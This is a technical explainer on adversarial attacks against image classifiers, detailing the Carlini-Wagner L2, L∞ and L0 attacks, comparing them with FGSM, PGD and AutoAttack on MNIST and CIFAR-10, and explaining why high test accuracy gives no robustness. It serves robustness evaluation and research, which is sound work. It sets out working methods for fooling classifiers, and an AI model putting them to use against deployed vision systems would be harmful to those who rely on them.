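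In Carlini and Wagner's experiments on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and with c above 1 it always succeeded but found larger changes, so they look for the smallest c that works. In 70% of cases, the resulting change was within 5% of the smallest that any c gave, and in 98% of cases it was within 30%.

No single value of c suits every image or network. If all the logits in the example were twice as large, the gap would be 6 − 4δ and the threshold for c would fall from 1.5 to 0.75, although the smallest change that works would still be 1.5. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) found that the best constant varied across MNIST images from $2^{-11}$ to $2^5$, a factor of about 65,000. Adversarially trained networks often needed larger constants.

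### The L2 attack in full

The attack keeps the pixels valid by optimising a different variable. For each pixel it introduces a number $w_i$ and sets

$$x'_i=\tfrac12\big(\tanh(w_i)+1\big).$$

The function tanh takes any number to a value between −1 and 1, so every choice of $w$ gives pixels between 0 and 1. The attack can then minimise without constraints:

$$\min_w\ \big\|x'-x\big\|_2^2 + c\cdot f(x'),\qquad f(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} z_i(x')-z_t(x'),\,-\kappa\Big).$$

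With κ = 0, the usual setting, $f$ is the amount by which the strongest rival's logit exceeds the target's, or zero once the target leads. The attack runs as follows:

1. Choose a target digit and a first value of c, and set $w$ so that $x'$ equals the original image.
2. Minimise the objective over $w$ for up to 10,000 iterations with Adam, a form of gradient descent that adjusts the step for each variable to the recent size of its gradient. Keep the closest image that the network classifies as the target.
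3. If the run found such an image, try a smaller c. If it did not, try a larger one. A binary search narrows the range in this way for a fixed number of rounds.
4. To escape poor local minima, start further runs from random points around the original image, no farther away than the closest adversarial example so far.
5. Round the pixels to the 256 grey levels and check the network's answer again.

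For an untargeted attack, the penalty becomes the correct digit's logit minus the largest of the others, again with a floor at −κ.

The first step is awkward on MNIST because most pixels are at or near 0 or 1, and reaching exactly 0 or 1 would take an infinite $w$. The released code for the L0 attack, *l0_attack.py* (Carlini, 2016), avoids this by shrinking the image by one part in two million before converting it. A background pixel then starts at a $w$ of about −7.6, where tanh is so flat that a small change in $w$ changes the pixel by only half a millionth as much. Plain gradient steps would be tiny there, but Adam largely compensates by scaling each variable's step. Carlini and Wagner report that plain gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum and Adam all gave equally good solutions, but that Adam converged much faster, coming within 5% of the optimum in 1,000 iterations 92% of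 the time.

The final rounding step matters because the attack stops so close to the boundary between two answers. Rounding moves each pixel by at most 1/510, or at most 0.055 in L2 over the whole image. That is small compared with typical distances of more than 1, but it can push the image back across the boundary. Carlini and Wagner repair such cases with a greedy search that changes one pixel at a time to a neighbouring grey level, and they report that it never failed. Rony and colleagues instead round at every iteration, so every intermediate image is valid. Earlier work mostly ignored the problem, which rarely affects an FGSM step of 0.1 because the step overshoots the boundary by more than rounding can undo.

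### Asking for a confident error

The parameter κ sets how far the target's logit must lead before the penalty stops falling. A larger κ makes the misclassification more confident but requires a larger change. In the one-dimensional example, κ = 1 requires 3 − 2δ to reach −1, which raises the smallest change from 1.5 to 2, and c must be at least 2.

That trade is worthwhile if the image has to fool a network whose weights the attacker doesn't know. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the training data, attacked one and tested the resulting images on the other. As κ rose from 0 to 20, the share of images that fooled the second network rose steadily to nearly 100%. When the second network used defensive distillation, a defence that greatly enlarges the logits, reaching that rate required a κ of 40. For measuring minimum distances, κ should stay at 0, since a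 higher value makes the attack change the image more than is needed to fool the network it targets.

### Seven penalties and three ways to keep pixels valid

Carlini and Wagner chose the logit gap after comparing seven penalties, each with three ways of keeping pixels valid. They ran all 21 combinations on 1,000 random instances, with 20 search steps over $c$ and 10,000 Adam iterations per step. The table gives their MNIST results for randomly chosen targets with the tanh substitution. In the table, $p$ is a softmax probability and $(u)^+$ is $\max(u,0)$.

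| Penalty | Form | Mean L2 distortion | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | cross-entropy | 4.35 | 100% |
| $f_2$ | $(\max_{i\neq t}p_i-p_t)^+$ | 3.22 | 44% |
| $f_3$ | softplus of the same difference | 3.47 | 44% |
| $f_4$ | $(0.5-p_t)^+$ | 4.03 | 55% |
| $f_5$ | logarithm of $p_t$ | 3.58 | 100% |
| $f_6$ | $(\max_{i\neq t}z_i-z_t)^+$ | 3.47 | 100% |
| $f_7$ | softplus of the same difference | 3.53 | 100% |

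The means cover only successful attacks, so the low figure for $f_2$ is misleading. It leaves out the 56% of cases where the attack failed, which were probably the harder ones. Against the hardest target digit for each image, $f_2$, $f_3$ and $f_4$ succeeded in 18%, 17% and 24% of cases, while the other four penalties always succeeded. Softplus did almost as well as the kinked version, presumably because 20 search steps were enough to find a good c for each image.

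These distortions can be compared only with each other. In the paper's main results, the L2 attack has a mean distortion of 1.76 on MNIST with random targets, about half the figure here for the same penalty.

The methods for keeping pixels valid made less difference, at least for the good penalties. With $f_6$, the mean was 3.47 for tanh, the method Carlini and Wagner adopted, and 3.41 for projection, which clips the pixels after every step and did slightly better. They object to projection because Adam and momentum carry information from one step to the next, and clipping changes the image without updating that information.

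The third method clips pixel values inside the objective and had a mean of 4.11. A pixel can drift to 1.3 while the network receives 1. Moving the pixel to 1.2 doesn't change the network's input, so the objective's slope with respect to that pixel is zero and the pixel stays stuck.

### Why probabilities make a poor penalty

Cross-entropy ($f_1$) always succeeded, with a mean distortion 25% above that of $f_6$, while three other penalties often failed. These results don't quite support Carlini and Wagner's claim that cross-entropy is the worst of the seven, but their explanation accounts for most of the weak results. They followed the straight line from each of 1,000 test images to its adversarial version and found that the target's logit changed almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. The target's probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve, which is nearly flat at the start.

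With only two classes, the calculation is short. If the correct digit leads by a logit gap of $u$, its cross-entropy is $\log(1+e^{-u})$, and the size of its slope with respect to the gap is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{u}}.$$

This slope is about one millionth at a gap of 13.9 and grows almost exponentially as the gap closes, reaching one half at a gap of zero. The gap itself has a constant slope of 1. Carlini and Wagner measured similar growth in real networks, where the average gradient of $f_1$ rose from $2^{-20}$, or about one millionth, near the original image to $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial example.

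No fixed c works at both ends of this path. Near the original image, c must be about a million to outweigh the distance term. Near the boundary, the gradient is about 500,000 times steeper, so the same c dominates the distance term and causes the greedy steps described above. Carlini and Wagner tried constants from $10^{-10}$ to $10^{10}$ with $f_4$, which is also nearly flat near the original image, and the average constant was $10^6$.

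This argument holds for the cross-entropy of the correct digit, but the printed formula for $f_1$ refers to the target. The slope of the target's cross-entropy with respect to the target's logit is $p_t-1$, which is close to −1 at the original image and therefore not tiny. $f_5$ did nearly as well as the logit gap, which may be evidence of this. The printed formula for $f_5$ can't be right, because it takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive, but if the intended formula was $-\log(2p_t)$, then $f_5$ is the target's cross-entropy minus a constant.

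Rony and colleagues point out two other drawbacks of cross-entropy in a search for the smallest change. It has no upper limit, so it can dominate the objective, and its gradient varies so much during the search that a suitable step size is hard to find. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) emphasises that the logit penalty is zero once the attack succeeds, so the attack can use its remaining steps purely to reduce the distance. Because the attack relies on logits, Carlini's code stops with an error if the network's outputs look like probabilities.

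### L∞: a falling cap

Replacing the L2 distance with the L∞ norm in the same objective works badly. The L∞ norm depends only on the largest change, so its gradient acts on one pixel at a time. If one pixel has changed by 0.50 and another by 0.49, the norm penalizes only the first. After the next step, the second change may be larger, and the first can then grow again. Carlini and Wagner found that gradient descent oscillated in this way and made almost no progress.

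Their solution is a cap τ that applies to every pixel at once:

$$\min_{\delta}\ c\cdot f(x+\delta)+\sum_i\big(|\delta_i|-\tau\big)^+ .$$

Changes below the cap add no penalty, but every change above it does, not just the largest. (The printed formula omits the absolute value, without which large negative changes would add no penalty.) The cap τ starts at 1, which allows any valid change. If the attack finds a solution with all changes below the cap, it multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues from that solution. It stops when it can no longer find a solution that meets the cap. Twelve reductions bring τ from 1 to 0.28, just below the usual MNIST budget of 0.3. The attack starts with a very small value of c and doubles it until the network gives the target answer.

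### L0: freezing pixels

The number of changed pixels has no useful gradient, so the L0 attack works by elimination. It first runs the L2 attack with every pixel free to change. For each pixel, it then multiplies the size of the change by the size of the penalty's gradient to estimate how much that pixel contributed to the error. It finds the pixel that contributed least, freezes it at its original value, and runs the L2 attack again on the rest. It repeats this until the L2 attack fails, then returns the last successful image.

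Freezing the pixels that had changed least, without using the gradient, gave L0 distances 1.5 times as large. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) describes the Carlini-Wagner L0 attack as the opposite of an earlier one, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which starts with no changed pixels and adds the most influential ones.

Freezing one pixel per round would take hundreds of rounds on MNIST, so the attack starts each round from the previous solution. Carlini's code also freezes several pixels at once, up to 0.3 times the square root of the number still changed, or six when 400 pixels are changed. The attack never unfreezes a pixel, so an early mistake is permanent. Carlini and Wagner therefore describe the final set of changed pixels as "minimal (but possibly not minimum)", meaning that the attack can't shrink it further but a different, smaller set may exist.

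On MNIST, the L0 attack changed 16 pixels on average when the target class was chosen at random. The changes are visible because the attack doesn't limit how much each pixel can change. Most of the L2 attack's changes are invisible.

### The price of the search

Carlini and Wagner estimated that their L2 and L∞ attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, and about 10 times slower than the iterated sign attack. They gave no exact times because they had written only some of the attacks to process hundreds of images in parallel. No attack took more than a few minutes per image, which is fast enough for someone trying to fool a particular system but far too slow for adversarial training.

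Rony and colleagues later compared the L2 attack with their own, Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), on the first 1,000 MNIST test images, using a network with 99.44% clean accuracy. DDN doesn't use c. At each iteration it takes a step along the gradient, then rescales the whole change to a chosen L2 length. That length is 5% shorter than the previous one if the current image already fools the network, and 5% longer otherwise. The step size doesn't depend on how steep the loss is, and in these runs it shrank from 1 at the start to 0.01 at the end.

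| Untargeted attack | Gradients | Time for 1,000 images | Success | Mean L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW, 9 values of c, up to 10,000 steps each | 54,007 | 857 s | 100% | 1.396 |
| CW, 1 value of c, 100 steps | 100 | 1.7 s | 99.4% | 1.592 |
| CW, 4 values of c, 25 steps each | 100 | 1.7 s | 100% | 1.738 |
| DDN, 100 steps | 100 | 1.5 s | 100% | 1.456 |
| DDN, 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 14.9 s | 100% | 1.424 |

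The full CW attack found the smallest changes on average, but they were about 4% smaller than those found by 100 steps of DDN and took more than 500 times as many gradients to find. When CW was limited to 100 gradients, it did worse than DDN, whether it used some of them to search for c or all of them on a single value. The limit reduced performance more in targeted attacks. Against the hardest target digit, the version with a single c succeeded on 31.7% of images, compared with 100% for the full attack.

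The CW attack can miss the smallest change even with 54,000 gradients. When Rony and colleagues kept the smallest change found by any of three attacks (CW, DDN and the older DeepFool), the mean distance fell from 1.396 for CW alone to 1.378. On the adversarially trained MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues, it fell from 2.08 to 1.69. Treating the CW distances as exact would therefore overestimate that network's average minimum distance by at least 23%.

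The settings also matter when others run the attack. Cinà and colleagues limited every attack in their benchmark to 2,000 passes through the network, counting both forward and backward passes. Most CW implementations default to 10,000 steps for each c, so the benchmark had to fit both the steps and the search for c within this smaller limit. On CIFAR-10, the L∞ version then found adversarial examples of any size for only 86% of images and ranked among the five worst L∞ attacks. This is weak evidence about the attack at its original settings, but it suggests that the attack can be unreliable with so few passes.

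### Two attacks called "CW"

Many papers use "CW" for something else: PGD with a different loss. The attack keeps its fixed budget, its small steps and its projection, but climbs the CW loss

$$\max_{i\neq y} z_i(x')-z_y(x')$$

instead of cross-entropy. This is the untargeted CW penalty with its sign reversed. It becomes positive as soon as some other digit has a larger logit than the correct one. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) calls this combination PGDCW, a clearer name that avoids the confusion.

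| | Full CW attack | PGD on the CW loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | the error | the budget |
| Looks for | the smallest change | the largest loss |
| Search over c | yes | no |
| Result for a test set | a distance for each image | accuracy at one budget |

The rows marked "CW" in the results of Mądry and colleagues refer to PGD on the CW loss. At an L∞ budget of 0.3, with 40 steps and one start, it left their adversarially trained MNIST network with 94.0% accuracy, or 93.9% with κ = 50. The matching figure for PGD on cross-entropy was 93.2%, so the CW loss was slightly less effective than cross-entropy inside PGD on this network. These results don't measure how the full attack would have done, since it would have searched for the smallest change with no budget. Its usual L2 version could not have supplied a comparable figure, because a change with a small L2 length may still alter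 one pixel by more than 0.3.

Inside PGD, the CW loss is more useful than cross-entropy when a network's logits are very large. The softmax probability of the correct digit is then so close to 1 that the gradient of cross-entropy almost vanishes, while the gradient of the difference between logits does not. However, *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (2021) reports that attacks using the CW loss can still fail badly on networks with exceptionally large logits. This led to the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, which divides one logit difference by another so that multiplying all the logits by the same number doesn't change the loss.

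## Which attack is stronger, and in what sense

FGSM is the weakest of the three attacks in most white-box tests. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), for example, calls CW attacks "generally more powerful but computationally more expensive than FGSM". Researchers often also rank CW above PGD, but that ranking is much less reliable because the two attacks usually have different goals. PGD typically searches for a misclassification within a fixed perturbation limit, while CW searches for the smallest perturbation that causes one.

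### What a comparison has to hold fixed

One attack is stronger than another at a fixed perturbation budget if it leaves the same network with lower accuracy. Which attack is stronger can depend on the network, the norm, the budget and the amount of computation, so a fair comparison keeps these the same for both attacks.

Two images are enough to show how the budget affects which attack is stronger. Suppose attack A can fool a network with a change of size 0.10 on the first image and 0.50 on the second, and attack B can do so with changes of 0.25 and 0.30.

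| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Mean size | Accuracy at ε = 0.2 | Accuracy at ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 50% | 50% |
| Attack B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.275 | 100% | 0% |

Attack A is stronger at a budget of 0.2, and attack B is stronger at 0.4. B also has the smaller mean, but the mean doesn't show that B fails completely at 0.2.

In real tests, the stronger attack can also depend on the budget. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, compared PGD with CWA, an attack unrelated to Carlini-Wagner. The attacker computed each change on some detectors and tried it on seven others. At budgets up to 16/255, CWA did better than PGD on all seven. At 32/255, PGD did better on three of them, and the average success rates of PGD, Auto-PGD and CWA were all between 88.7% and 89.9%.

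An attack's lead can also depend on how much computation is allowed. *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (2025) plotted accuracy under attack against the amount of computation used on three sets of colour images. Its method, Spiking-PGD, did better than PGD and two other iterated sign attacks, and its lead was largest when computation was scarce. Comparing the methods only when they use little computation would therefore overestimate the advantage of Spiking-PGD in longer runs.

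### At a fixed budget on MNIST

Mądry and colleagues ran several white-box attacks on their adversarially trained MNIST network, all with an L∞ budget of 0.3. The network's clean accuracy was 98.8%.

| Attack | Steps | Starting points | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD on the CW loss | 40 | 1 | 94.0% |
| PGD on the CW loss, κ = 50 | 40 | 1 | 93.9% |
| PGD on cross-entropy | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
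| Targeted attack | 40 | 1 | 92.7% |
| PGD on cross-entropy | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD on cross-entropy | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD on cross-entropy | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

FGSM is the weakest attack, as expected. Accuracy differs by 2.4 points between FGSM and the PGD run on cross-entropy that uses the fewest gradients, and by 3.9 points between that run and the one that uses the most. Readers can therefore tell little about a PGD attack's strength unless they know the number of steps and starting points. Additional computation also has diminishing returns. With 20 starting points, going from 40 steps to 100 raises the number of gradients per image from 800 to 2,000 and lowers accuracy by another 1.1 points.

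The public challenge used a sister network, with the same training method and the same budget. Its white-box leaderboard recorded these results, among others:

| Attack | Date | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | November 2017 | 96.36% |
| PGD, 100 steps | November 2017 | 92.52% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 50 restarts | November 2017 | 89.62% |
| Square Attack | January 2020 | 88.25% |
| PGD from more varied starting points | February 2020 | 88.13% |
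| Guided Local Attack | August 2021 | 88.00% |

The challenge stopped taking entries in May 2022. Fifty restarts had lowered the accuracy under 100-step PGD by 2.90 points, and later entries lowered it by another 1.62 points.

Entrants to the leaderboard submitted a file of 10,000 altered images and could use any amount of computation to produce it. One 2019 entry merged the results of several settings. A later entry may therefore have done better because of a better method, more effort or both.

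Square Attack uses only the network's output scores, yet it lowered the network's accuracy more than PGD with 50 restarts, which computes 5,000 gradients per image. An attack with more information about the network may therefore find fewer errors.

Attacks using cross-entropy were slightly stronger than those using the CW loss on both MNIST networks. On the challenge network, accuracy under PGD with 100 steps and one start was 92.52% with cross-entropy and 93.04% with the CW loss. With 50 restarts, the figures were 89.62% and 89.71%, a difference of nine images in 10,000.

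Croce and Hein found the opposite in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. On 43 models trained to resist L∞ changes, PGD with momentum and a step size of a quarter of the budget left an average accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.42% with the CW loss. The loss that makes PGD stronger therefore depends on the network, and the MNIST result does not carry over to other defences.

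### Attacking one network to fool another

FGSM can be stronger than PGD when the attacker cannot access the target's gradients and must compute the changes on a different network. Mądry and colleagues tested this using a network with a different architecture. FGSM was the stronger attack, reducing their adversarially trained network's accuracy to 95.4%, compared with 96.4% for PGD. PGD was stronger when they used a separately trained copy of the target, with accuracy at 96.0% under PGD and 96.8% under FGSM.

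The black-box half of the challenge had a similar reversal. With changes computed on the public adversarially trained network, accuracy on the secret one was 97.66% under FGSM and 97.79% under PGD. This may be because PGD's many steps fit the change to details of the public network that the secret one doesn't share. The differences are small, but they mean that FGSM can be called the weakest attack only in white-box settings.

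### At the smallest distance

Carlini and Wagner compared their L∞ attack with minimum-distance versions of FGSM and iterated FGSM. For each image and target digit, they searched for the smallest ε at which each of these two attacks succeeded. The iterated attack took steps of 1/256. The table gives the mean L∞ size of the changes for the first 1,000 MNIST test images, on an ordinary network with 99.5% clean accuracy.

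| Target digit | CW | Iterated sign attack | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest for each image | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Random | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.26, with 42% success |
| Hardest for each image | 0.23 | 0.26 | never succeeded |

FGSM takes a single step, which is an especially poor way to reach a chosen digit. With random targets, it failed at every ε in 58% of cases, while the other two attacks always succeeded. FGSM's mean leaves out those failures, which were probably the harder cases, so the true gap is probably wider than the one between 0.26 and 0.19.

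CW's advantage over the iterated attack was much smaller, about 16% for random targets and 7% for the easiest targets, and CW took about ten times as long. Carlini and Wagner were comparing their own attack with an iterated attack they ran at a single step size, so more tuning of the iterated attack might have narrowed the gap.

On CIFAR-10, the order is reversed only for the easiest target, where the mean change was 0.0078 for the iterated attack and 0.0092 for CW. This contradicts the paper's claim that its attacks are "never worse" than earlier ones, although the difference is only about a third of a grey level.

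The usual MNIST budget of 0.3 is probably too large to reveal these differences. Both attacks needed less than half of that on average to cause the easiest error, so both would fool this ordinary network on most images, perhaps nearly all, and could score the same.

### Converting between norms

The most widely used CW attack measures changes in L2, while the usual MNIST budget is in L∞. For a change δ that affects $k$ pixels, the two norms are related by

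$$\|\delta\|_\infty \;\le\; \|\delta\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{k}\,\|\delta\|_\infty .$$

With all 784 pixels, $\sqrt{k}$ is 28, so a change of 0.3 in every pixel has an L2 length of 8.4. An attacker can always make such a change, because any pixel value between 0 and 1 can move by 0.3 in at least one direction. Carlini and Wagner found far shorter L2 changes on their ordinary MNIST network, averaging 1.36 for the easiest target, 1.76 for a random one and 2.60 for the hardest.

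The 8.4 is the longest L2 change that the L∞ budget allows, not the shortest one that would fool the network, so it doesn't show that CW needs only about a fifth of the change that PGD needs. PGD with sign steps doesn't minimise L2 length, because changing more pixels doesn't use up any more of its L∞ budget.

A short L2 change also does not necessarily fit the L∞ budget of 0.3. A change of L2 length 1.76 alters each pixel by 0.063 if it is spread evenly over the image, but by 0.88 if it is spread evenly over only four pixels. It has to involve at least 35 pixels to stay within the budget.

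An L2 distance shows whether a network can be fooled within the L∞ budget only when the distance is very small or very large. If the smallest L2 change that fools the network is 0.3 or less, that change also fits the L∞ budget, so the network fails there too. If it is longer than 8.4, no change within the L∞ budget can fool the network. Between these values either result is possible, and all three CW averages fall in this range.

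Published evaluations sometimes mix the two norms. *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* (2025) tested an MNIST defence with FGSM and PGD at an L∞ budget of 0.3, but with CW and DeepFool at an L2 budget of 4. Each budget allows changes that the other doesn't. An attacker can turn 16 pixels from pure background to full ink under the L2 budget, but not under the L∞ budget. The L∞ budget allows a change of 0.3 to all 784 pixels, while the L2 budget allows that for at most 177. If the defence has lower accuracy under CW than under PGD, the cause may therefore be the budget rather than the attack.

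An attack that is stronger than another in one norm may be weaker in a different norm. Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD on their adversarially trained MNIST network with L2 budgets, and described its accuracy as "quite good" even at 4.5. But Rony and colleagues found that the network's average L2 distance to an adversarial example is at most 1.69, which means that no more than 38% of images can have a distance above 4.5. PGD had therefore missed many adversarial examples in L2, although it was a strong attack on the same network in L∞.

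### PGD and CW on one scale

Cinà and colleagues put fixed-budget and minimum-distance attacks on a common scale. They allowed each attack at most 2,000 passes through the network per image. For fixed-budget attacks, they divided these passes among ten runs with different values of ε. They doubled ε after a failure and halved it after a success until they had one value that failed and one that succeeded, then narrowed the range by binary search. This produced a distance for every image, as a minimum-distance attack would.

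For each image, they then took the smallest distance that any attack had found as the best known answer. An attack's score compares its robust-accuracy curve, $\rho_a(\varepsilon)$, with the curve for these best known distances, $\rho_*(\varepsilon)$:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0-\int_0^{\varepsilon_0}\rho_a(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0-\int_0^{\varepsilon_0}\rho_*(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}.$$

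Here $\rho(0)$ is the clean accuracy and $\varepsilon_0$ is the smallest budget at which the best known attacks leave no image correctly classified. Suppose the best known distances for three images are 1, 2 and 4, and an attack finds 1, 3 and 4. Then $\varepsilon_0$ is 4, and the area under each curve is the mean distance, 8/3 for the attack and 7/3 for the best known distances. The score is (4 − 8/3) / (4 − 7/3), or 80%. An attack that matches the best known distance on every image scores 100%.

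The benchmark covers CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but not MNIST. It tested several public implementations of most attacks. For five CIFAR-10 networks, the highest L2 scores that any implementation reached were:

| Network | PGD | CW | One-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.1% | 96.0% | 45.5% |
| With a certified defence | 68.9% | 60.3% | 45.6% |
| Adversarially trained to resist unseen attacks | 87.3% | 95.2% | 25.6% |
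| With a defence that obscures gradients | 80.3% | 79.0% | 38.6% |
| Adversarially trained with data augmentation | 94.9% | 95.5% | 36.0% |

The one-step attack, an L2 version of FGSM, is the weakest on every network. PGD and CW tie on the ordinary network, but CW is clearly better on the third network and PGD on the second, so neither is consistently stronger.

These are the best implementations, and others can be much worse. On the last network in the table, PGD scored between 29.4% and 94.9% depending on the software library. At the low end, it did worse than FGSM, the one-step attack. PGD is reliably stronger than FGSM only if it is implemented well and run with sensible settings.

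The L∞ version of CW did badly when limited to 2,000 passes. One implementation averaged 62.5% over the five networks, slightly below FGSM at 62.9% and far below Auto-PGD at 97.5%. The other scored 81.4% on the network with obscured gradients but only 0.6% on the network trained to resist unseen attacks, where it always caused an error but needed very large changes.

### AutoAttack

If the order of attacks changes from one network to the next, an evaluator cannot know in advance which one to run. Croce and Hein responded with AutoAttack, their worst-case combination of four attacks:

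- Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, with one run of 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD on a targeted version of the DLR loss, with 100 steps for each of nine wrong classes.
- A targeted version of FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack, which searches for a small change instead of using up a fixed budget. It also gets 100 steps for each of nine classes.
- Square Attack, with one run of 5,000 queries.

The targeted loss needed a small correction. The original DLR loss divides the gap between the correct logit and its strongest rival by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. If an attacker simply replaced the rival with a target class $t$, and $t$ happened to have the third-largest logit, the two gaps would be identical while the network still answered correctly. The loss would stay at −1 and have no slope. Croce and Hein therefore use

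$$-\,\frac{z_y-z_t}{z_{(1)}-\tfrac12\big(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)}\big)},$$

where $z_{(1)}$, $z_{(3)}$ and $z_{(4)}$ are the largest, third-largest and fourth-largest logits.

The four attacks are useful together because they tend to fail for different reasons. Very large logits can stall Auto-PGD on cross-entropy but not on the DLR loss. Misleading gradients can defeat the first three attacks but not Square Attack. In the L2 tests of Cinà and colleagues' benchmark, FAB scored about 97% on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network but about 1% on the one with obscured gradients, where Auto-PGD scored up to 95.8%. Someone who tested that second network with FAB alone would have greatly overestimated its robustness. No attack in the benchmark averaged 100%, which is another reason to combine several.

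AutoAttack also has no settings to tune for each defence. This helps because designers who test their own defence have little incentive to search for the step size that lowers its accuracy most. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. It nearly always gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than ten percentage points.

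Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack. RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, takes the same approach. It lists each defence's accuracy under AutoAttack alongside the best known accuracy estimate, as *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) explains. That paper also replaced Croce and Hein's hand-picked combination of attacks with an automatic search for attacks that work well together.

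AutoAttack is still the usual reference. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) calls it the standard protocol for evaluating robustness, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) uses accuracy under AutoAttack as its main measure. Because AutoAttack combines several attacks, evaluators don't have to choose between them. They still have to choose a norm and a budget, and the result is an upper bound on robust accuracy for that choice only.

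### All three attacks in one evaluation

Some recent papers still report FGSM, PGD and CW separately. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) tests classifiers that assign an image to the class of the nearest stored example, or prototype. A neural network converts the image and the prototypes into short lists of numbers, and the classifier measures the distances between these lists. The paper proposes a training method that penalizes the network when a little noise in an image moves its list too far.

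The paper reports accuracy under FGSM and PGD over a range of L∞ budgets, which on MNIST runs from 0 to 0.4 in steps of 0.01, and reports CW separately as a mean L2 distance. On MNIST, the new method does better under all three attacks. At ε = 0.2, the prototype classifier with the penalty kept about 81% accuracy under FGSM and 53% under PGD, so an evaluation with FGSM alone would have overstated its robust accuracy by at least 28 points. PGD reduced the accuracy of every classifier without the penalty to nearly zero. The mean CW distance for the prototype classifier rose from 1.57 without the penalty to 2.93 with it.

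On CIFAR-10, the penalty improved the prototype classifier's accuracy under FGSM and PGD but left the mean CW distance unchanged at 0.194. These results are compatible because a defence can help against L∞ changes without increasing the average L2 distance.

Results on a third dataset, a small set of ImageNet photographs, are a reason to treat the CW figures with caution. The penalty raised the prototype classifier's mean distance there from 0.387 to 0.414, or 7%. But the mean for an ordinary linear classifier, trained without the penalty, rose from 0.36 to 0.46, or 28%, between two runs. Khan and colleagues call CW the least stable of their attacks and attribute part of the variation to the attack itself. Given that variation, the 7% gain is too small to count as evidence that the penalty helped.

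Their PGD accuracy figures are probably too high as well. They used 40 steps on MNIST with a single random start, and left AutoAttack for future work. For the network that Mądry and colleagues trained, using 20 starts instead of one lowered accuracy under 40-step PGD by 2.8 points. The drop for a prototype classifier could be smaller or much larger, so the 53% is best read as a loose upper bound.

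## Why 99% test accuracy gives no protection

The ordinary MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained classifies 9,920 of the 10,000 test images correctly, but only 640 after a single FGSM step with an L∞ budget of 0.3. So at least 9,280 of the correctly classified images have an adversarial example within the budget, and the true number is probably higher because FGSM is a weak attack. Carlini and Wagner attacked a slightly more accurate network without a fixed budget, and could make it classify every image they tried as any of the nine wrong digits.

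### What the test score leaves out

High test accuracy and near-total failure under attack are compatible, because the two scores measure different things. The argument runs as follows:

1. Test accuracy estimates how often the network is right on images drawn at random from the same source as the test set.
2. An attack searches the neighbourhood of each image for the worst point.
3. Random draws almost never produce those worst points.
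4. Accuracy can therefore approach 100% even if nearly every image has an error close by.

The test score estimates average performance very well. With 10,000 images and an accuracy of 99.2%, the margin of error is about 0.2 percentage points. A larger test set would narrow that margin but would still leave out the inputs that an attack searches for.

Those points must be rare, given the test score. If the network misclassifies 0.8% of images from the source, then all such errors, including any attacked images, have a combined probability of about 0.8%. Most attacked MNIST images are probably much rarer than that, because they have a faint grey pattern over a normally blank background.

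Misclassified inputs can be rare and still look natural. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained a network to tell which of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions a point lay on, one with radius 1 and the other with radius 1.3. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones. The researchers then ran a version of PGD that never left the sphere, so every point it visited was as likely as any other. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

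An accurate network can be fragile, but it doesn't have to be. The adversarially trained MNIST network has almost the same clean accuracy as the ordinary one and keeps most of it under PGD. Robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, but high clean accuracy doesn't guarantee any minimum level of robust accuracy.

### Many small changes in the same direction

A misclassified input can be very close to an image and still be almost impossible to find by chance, because an image has so many pixels. Suppose the correct digit's logit exceeds the next-highest logit by a gap that changes linearly with the pixels. The gap's slope for each of the 784 pixels has a size of 0.05, with some slopes positive and some negative, and the budget ε is 0.1.

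An attacker who knows the slopes moves every pixel by 0.1 in the direction that narrows the gap. Each pixel contributes 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, and together they narrow the gap by

$$784\times 0.005=3.92 .$$

If the signs of the changes are random instead, most of the contributions cancel out. The typical shift is then

$$\sqrt{784}\times 0.005=0.14 ,$$

which is smaller by a factor of 28, the square root of the number of pixels.

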